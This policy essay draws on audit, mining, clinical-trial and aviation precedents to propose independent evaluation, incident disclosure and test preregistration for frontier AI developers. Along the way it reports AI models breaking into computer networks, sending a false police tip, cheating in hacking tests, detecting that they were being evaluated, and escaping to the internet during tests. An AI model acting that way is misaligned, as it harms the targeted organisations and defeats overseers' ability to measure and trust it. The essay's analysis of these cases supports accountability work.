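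Founder control also makes collection harder. When the SEC was writing Rule 10D-1, two commenters suggested exempting companies with a controlling owner, partly because such an owner has stronger ways to discipline executives, including threatening to dismiss them, but the SEC refused. That reasoning doesn't apply to SpaceX, where the controlling owner is also the executive. Directors whom a founder can replace are unlikely to sue him for billions of dollars, and delisting the company would mainly hurt the other shareholders. An outside trustee could instead hold the award shares until the recovery period ended, and cancel them if the evaluator found against the company.

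## Auditors the audited company does not choose

If an outside evaluator's finding could cancel a leader's shares, the company should not be free to pick a friendly evaluator. Yet most auditors work for the company they check. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of a group of Indian factories. The experiment is the best available evidence on whether auditors become more honest when the audited company neither chooses nor pays them.

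### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could ban an auditor for false reports, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

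In practice a factory could shop around for a good result. Factories under these rules paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

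Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said, which covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges were not allowed to audit factories of this size, so they could not win audit work by pleasing them.

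In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. They scored each reading like this:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

For one measure of water pollution, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203, so an auditor who reported 29 where the college measured 130 would have an error of about −0.5. The researchers averaged these errors across pollutants and paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

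### What the repeat readings found

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and 73 per cent as only just within it. The colleges found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory obeying the law. A false reading slightly below the limit kept a factory out of trouble without making it look suspiciously clean.

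The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of the smoke readings as just within the limit, compared with 14 per cent when the colleges measured.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore came from ordinary auditors reporting more honestly when a favourable report no longer won them business, rather than from attracting more honest auditors.

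About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from less water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

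The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. Accurate reports changed what factories did mainly where a bad report had consequences. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

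### Which change mattered?

The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central pay and repeat readings each contributed, because all three started together. The bonuses came a year later, and reported pollution at those factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could also be responsible.

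Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and go on inventing readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even with some checks. The old three-year limit failed on its own because a factory that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. In 2002 three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make US companies rotate their auditors too. Congress refused, and judging by Gujarat, rotation alone might not have achieved much.

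The experiment lasted only two years, and some factories might have started bribing the colleges if it had run longer. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300.

### US company audits after 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act includes one part of the Gujarat package, the checks on auditors. Since 2002 a nonprofit board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has decided who may audit listed companies. It inspects some of the audits and can fine the auditors. The law also limits the other services an auditor can sell to a client, because Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other work than for the audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, though independent directors now make the decision.

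Inspections seem to help. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, so researchers could compare those auditors with foreign auditors open to inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied the gradual introduction of inspections in the United States and found that investors reacted more strongly to profit announcements after inspections began. Investors reacted similarly when companies adopted clawbacks.

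An inspection is much less useful if the auditor knows which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and its staff reworked the files beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires auditors of larger listed companies to check internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to catch errors and fraud. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared small companies just above and just below the size at which the control rules first applied. Companies that had to comply reported profits more cautiously, but paid much higher audit fees and lost market value overall. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent,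 when a company lost its exemption from the control audit, an increase that would be trivial for a frontier developer.

An audit of controls may suit AI companies better than an audit of individual claims. An auditor who asked how often Anthropic searched its records, and for what, might have uncovered the false tip to the police sooner, while checking the company's published statements would not have.

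### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when the seller of a product pays for its safety grade. Before the financial crisis, banks turned thousands of home loans into securities and needed a high rating to sell them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one with the most favourable view. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

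Like many investors, the agencies also honestly but wrongly assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that this mistake was not the only problem. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the banks. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that an investor-paid agency and a company-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

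The agencies had valuable reputations and few competitors, which should have made them careful but did not. The same could happen if AI companies rely on a handful of respected evaluators.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to charge for their work upfront, so that they would be paid even if the bank chose another agency. In 2010 the Senate voted for a system closer to Gujarat's, in which a public board would assign an agency to each new security. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

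### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

A company can influence a test without influencing the tester, as Meta did with Llama 4. LMArena, a public leaderboard, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had come second. Meta disclosed in the small print that the result belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the model it had released. When LMArena tested the released model, it came 32nd.

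LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied training the model on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. Private testing can inflate a score even without special tuning. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that score misleads people, even though the score is real.

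There is no evidence that Mark Zuckerberg's large stake in Meta caused any of this, and engineers' ordinary wish to see their model rank well could also explain it. The episode is more useful as evidence about how outsiders check a company's claims. Visitors voted independently of Meta, but Meta chose what they voted on. The correction took only days because Meta had released the model for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their strongest models this way.

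### Who checks frontier models in late 2026

Frontier developers now let some outsiders examine their models much more closely than LMArena could. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its latest results on 1 December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped because of an infrastructure problem. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

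AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI has no shares in OpenAI and doesn't depend on it for money. But AISI has described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "voluntary collaborations", so a company that disliked a report could refuse to take part next time.

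Anthropic is trying a different approach by bringing evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture inside the company. Under a partnership announced in September, Accenture staff will test models, watch them during training, speak to employees and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

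Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because the two have had a commercial partnership since 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Restrictions like those on company auditors would probably make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and being its commercial partner.

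The arrangement with the nonprofit METR looks more independent. In October Anthropic began giving six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions on safety without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which at least removes their equity incentive. METR funded its earlier work with donations rather than fees from AI companies, though it accepted free use of their models.

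| | Gujarat's new system | AISI and OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | Researchers, at random | AISI and OpenAI agree to work together | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | A central fund | The British government | Donors, in METR's earlier work | Anthropic |
| Access | Chimneys and waste pipes | Models without cyber safeguards | Similar to an employee's | Similar to an employee's |
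| Who controls publication | The report goes to the regulator | AISI publishes | METR publishes, with no Anthropic veto | No settled rules |
| Random repeat checks | A fifth of readings | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | None announced | None announced | None announced |

AISI's funding is the closest to that of the Gujarat auditors, while METR has better access. Both lack the protection of random assignment, because a developer can decide not to invite them back, and no second evaluator routinely checks their work. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, a much stronger threat than a fine under California's SB 53.

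Inside access still seems worth having, since gathering records for METR led Anthropic to discover its fourth break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about timing is correct. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too little access or money, or if companies ignore them when making decisions.

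### Can a second evaluator repeat the test?

Test results for an AI model are easier to recheck than chimney smoke readings in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model and two evaluators can run the same test on it months apart. Smoke changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest college can get different readings. The evaluators do need to be sure they are testing the same copy with the same settings, which was the problem with Llama 4.

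Chance makes single results unreliable, though. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier simulated attack three times out of ten. A newer version managed it six times out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two groups of ten attempts by an unchanged model would differ by that much fairly often, so these figures alone do not show that the model had improved. The 12 successes in 12 attempts in December are much clearer evidence, because they would be very unlikely if the model's true success rate in that test were below about 74 per cent.

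AISI found that models achieved more when it let them use more computing power, so two honest evaluators who set different limits could reach different conclusions. It also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

Unlike a chimney being tested for emissions, an AI model can sometimes detect the test. In one AISI experiment, an AI agent inside a supposedly sealed environment worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, repeating the test will give the same misleading result. This matters most for claims that a model is safe. It matters less for a demonstration that a model can break into a network, because the model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

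Repeating a test of a powerful hacking model can also be dangerous. Unlike taking a second smoke sample, it creates another chance for the model to attack a real organisation. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations, including one at AISI with some safeguards switched off.

There is also more disagreement about what to measure in AI safety than there was in Gujarat, where each pollutant had a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. Repeating a poor test can expose a false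 score, but it won't make the test a good measure of safety.

A Gujarat-style check would therefore work best for claims about what a model can do and for records of what it has done. A second evaluator could search a random fifth of a company's logs again for safety incidents, without telling the company or the first evaluator which fifth. If the company had concealed one incident, this check would have at most a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If it had concealed ten, scattered independently through the logs, the chance of finding at least one would be about 89 per cent. In the earlier example, a leader who sold everything at the peak would stop profiting from a false claim once the chance of detection reached 50 per cent. Random checks could therefore deter companies from routinely hiding incidents, but a company with a single bad incident might still risk hiding it.

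The logs would have to be complete, and the evaluator would have to recognise an incident in them. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that all the developers paid into. But few organisations have the necessary skills, and learning a developer's systems takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments would save money and reduce disruption, but would give the evaluator and the company more time to become friendly.

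## Compulsory publication of accidents and test results

An outside evaluator may find an incident that a company missed or hid, but the public learns of it only if someone is required to publish it. Researchers have measured the effects of a US law that made mining companies list their already public safety violations in financial reports, and of rules that made medical researchers announce in advance what their trials would measure. Aviation instead collects many of its incident reports in confidence.

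### Mine safety in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) publishes such citations on its website, but investors may never have looked there. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also produced the compulsory clawback.

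Since August 2010, mine owners that report to the SEC have had to list their violations in every quarterly and annual report. They must do so separately for each mine, according to *SEC Adopts Final Rules Regarding Mining Safety Disclosure Required Under Dodd-Frank* (Posner, 2011). Under the U.S. Code, they must report flagrant violations, imminent danger orders and the dollar value of proposed penalties, among other things. After an imminent danger order, the company must also file a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news, within four business days. Coal People, a trade magazine, complained that companies have to report violations that the Mine Safety and Health Administration later reduces or cancels. That is hard on the companies, but it stops them from omitting a violation by disputing it.

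*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. MSHA inspected both groups and put their records online before and after the law, but only the first group had to repeat the records in its financial reports. If safety improved more in that group, the likely cause was the inclusion of the records in financial reports, because they were already public.

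Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the comparison mines. Productivity fell by 0.9 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*.

Mines report their own injuries and might have left some out, but inspectors write the citations, so the safety gains were probably real. The loss of productivity also suggests the mines did something costly. However, Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, and the disaster may have frightened other listed owners more than private ones.

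Christensen and his colleagues think investors noticed the filings, which they call "the billboards of the financial community". When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average fall in company value at only 0.39 per cent.

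*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that investors did not react to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures and usually did not react to a single death. They could still have reacted to urgent notices about individual dangerous events, which are easier to spot than a row in a quarterly table. Safety may also have improved because executives had to read the figures before signing the report, even if investors did not react.

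Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act worked badly. It made companies disclose whether their products contained minerals that might be financing the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Maciá (2023) examined three years of these disclosures in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*. Companies that reported a higher risk had higher revenue and share returns than those that reported a lower risk, and the number of companies reporting a higher risk did not fall. Maciá suggests that investors took the admission as a sign of honesty or of attention to profit. Investors in AI could react just as perversely if they took a model's break-in as proof of its skill.

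If investors do punish incidents, compulsory publication changes the incentives of a leader who holds shares. The founder in the earlier example had a $15 billion stake, so an incident report that cut her company's value by 1.4 per cent would cost her $210 million. While publication is voluntary, she can avoid that loss by keeping quiet. If publication is compulsory and regulators would probably catch her hiding an incident, she can protect her wealth only by preventing it.

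### Naming the main result in advance

A drug trial can measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each measure has a one-in-20 chance of looking like a success by luck. Researchers who name one measure in advance have a 5 per cent chance of reporting a success, while those who pick the best of ten unrelated measures afterwards have a 40 per cent chance. To prevent this, researchers can register the trial's main measure, called the primary outcome, before they know the results. The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

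*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
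| Significant harm on the primary outcome | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Their researchers could have presented these 12 trials as successes if they had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. Tougher comparison treatments did not explain the change, since 64 per cent of the later trials used a placebo, compared with 60 per cent of the earlier ones. Money from drug companies should have produced more positive results, not fewer. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the change.

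The dates in their tables suggest another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, and some had been running for years when the registry opened, so their researchers registered them before publishing but could not have done so before starting.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, used a stricter test and a much larger sample. They counted a trial as preregistered only if it was registered by the day it began. Among 4,810 drug trials, those registered late showed a jump in the number of primary results just past the 5 per cent threshold at which scientists usually call a result significant. This suggests that researchers had adjusted the analysis or held back results that fell short. The preregistered trials showed no such jump, and the difference remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by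 the same sponsor. They also cite studies that found little benefit from preregistration. One, on economics experiments, found that registration alone made no difference but a complete analysis plan did.

Registration may also limit the influence of money on published results. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared how the same psychiatric drugs performed in trials with different funders. A drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three others. Most of the gap arose because unfavourable results went unpublished. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration, although other rules and norms were changing too.

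US law also requires many sponsors to post their results within a year of finishing a trial. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the studies very likely to be covered, and in March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said they should publish "regardless of the data's influence on the company's share price". The penalties are weak. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, though the government can also withhold grants.

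A duty to report results seems to help even when it is weakly enforced. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results in the registry for 46 per cent of the universities' trials, and cites 77 per cent for trials under a legal or funder's mandate. Some researchers avoid the duty by leaving finished trials marked "ongoing", according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. But the FDA can use the registry to count missing results, while nobody can do this for unregistered tests of AI models.

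### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, but it had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021). In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

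NASA runs the system because the FAA realised that people would not trust reports to an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA removes the names of people and companies from the reports. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation in time can also escape the penalty if no crime or accident was involved. The law firm Shackelford notes that the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules. The system received more than 106,000 reports in 2023, and NASA says nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality.

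The public gets much less from this system than it does from the mine reports. Only about 7 per cent of the reports appear in the online database, according to AOPA, and they omit company names, so investors cannot use them to compare airlines. The totals do not measure danger, because they also depend on how willing people are to report. But if NASA published everything with names, many pilots would stop reporting.

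Aviation handles this trade-off partly by treating accidents and near misses differently. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes detailed findings, a capacity that *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says AI incident databases lack. Confidential reporting covers near misses. EU law makes some aviation reports compulsory while protecting the people who file them, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the AI Act.

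AI developers could likewise be required to publish incidents that affected outsiders, while their staff could report near misses in confidence. A confidential report doesn't move the share price, so an employee with most of her savings in the company's shares could file one without losing money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the aviation system as a way to encourage reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on a proposal to separate AI incident reports from liability and create independent investigators.

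Confidentiality would be harder to guarantee than in aviation. If only five researchers knew that a model had escaped from a test, removing their names from the report would not hide them from their employer. AI staff also have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so the law would have to protect them against dismissal as well as official penalties.

### What counts as one incident

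A mining company's report is easy to check because an inspector has already decided what counts as a violation. AI has no such inspectors and no agreed definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that some definitions include near misses, while others require actual harm. There is also no agreement on whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, so a company could count it as one incident or as 700.

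A legal definition should therefore use events that can be confirmed from logs, without a judgement about severity or the model's intentions. One category could be a model entering a computer system without the system owner's permission, counted once for each organisation affected. Under that definition, Anthropic would have reported four break-ins and OpenAI at least one. The false tip to Philadelphia police would need a separate category, because the model used a form that was open to the public. A regulator would have to update the list as new kinds of failure appear.

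A company could evade the definition by claiming that the owner had given permission, or by searching fewer logs. The mine study counted citations per hour of inspection because inspectors who spend longer at a mine find more. AI companies could similarly publish how much they searched. In this invented example, the company searches a random sample of its logs each quarter:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
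|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 10 | 4 |
| Share of logs searched | 50% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents in all logs | 20 | 40 |

The company found fewer incidents in the second quarter than in the first, but probably had twice as many. It would also need to count complaints from outside. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

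### When the clock starts

A mining company's four business days start when it receives the inspectorate's order, a date the company cannot postpone. AI incident laws generally count from when the developer learns of the incident. Under a four-day limit from discovery, Anthropic's report on the first three break-ins would have come on the last permitted day, and its reports on the fourth break-in and the police tip would have been late. The limit would not have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to find the tip.

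Companies should therefore publish both the date each incident happened and the date they discovered it. Logs normally record when it happened. The discovery date is easier to manipulate, because a company can call its early work a preliminary review and say that it discovered the incident only when the review ended. The law could define the discovery date as the date an employee, an automated monitor or an outsider first flagged the event.

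Short deadlines can also lead to mistakes like those in Anthropic's first account of its break-ins. The first notice could therefore cover only what the model did, when and to whom, and the company could explain the incident after investigating it.

### A table in the quarterly report

A rule modelled on the mine law would require companies to report the number of incidents, the share of logs searched and the delay before discovery in every quarterly report, and to file a Form 8-K after a serious incident. Companies would have to report these facts whether or not they were material.

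Woody objects that rules like this stretch the idea of materiality "to a breaking point", and that the mine law leaves out companies that do not report to the SEC. The second objection is especially serious for AI, because OpenAI has not listed its shares and so might have to publish nothing. The rule would also give it another reason to stay private. A listed developer could hire a private contractor to run its riskiest tests and claim that the contractor was responsible for any incident.

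Congress could close both gaps by applying the duty to every developer above a certain revenue, as California does with its safety framework requirement, and by making developers report whatever their models do when contractors use them. Private developers would have to publish somewhere other than a financial report. The mine study suggests that an obscure government website would have less effect than a financial report, so regulators would have to make the figures easy to find and compare.

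The rule would also have to cover models before release. In medicine, ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most, including the earliest drug trials, fall outside the legal reporting duty. A rule limited to released models would likewise have missed several of the AI incidents of 2026.

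### Tests registered before the model is ready

Several recent proposals would bring registration to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers what result would have changed their conclusion. They get full credit only if they say whether they recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a checklist asking for a public plan, time-stamped before anyone built the test. *Reproducibility* (2025) favours compulsory registration for AI research but acknowledges that it can make projects slower and more stressful.

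Researchers have already shown that this is practical. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its method on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. It then tested six models released after that date and treated only the first model's result as confirmation. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its questions, pass marks and grading scripts before collecting any results, and its software stopped if the model that answered was not the exact version named. A similar check for the released version of Llama 4 would have prevented Meta from using a specially tuned one.

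A public registry could count each developer's registered tests and show what share had no published results, as the FDA does for clinical trials. Results could be due on the day the model went on sale, so that companies could not hide bad ones by leaving tests marked as unfinished. Developers would also have to name a few main tests in advance, because otherwise they might register 200 and advertise the best score. ClinicalTrials.gov lets researchers edit their entries and keeps the old versions, but does not display them prominently. An AI registry should show the original entry first.

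Developers could most easily evade registration by running a test in private and registering it only if the model did well. This would be easier than with a drug trial, which can take years, because a benchmark can be run in an afternoon. Requiring registration before the final stage of training would help, but developers routinely test unfinished models and could still guess which tests the finished one would do well on. For the most important claims, an outside evaluator would have to choose the questions and keep them secret until the model was finished.

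As *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out, AI capabilities change quickly, so tests can also become outdated while a model is in training. Developers should therefore remain free to publish results from other tests, as long as they label those tests as chosen afterwards.
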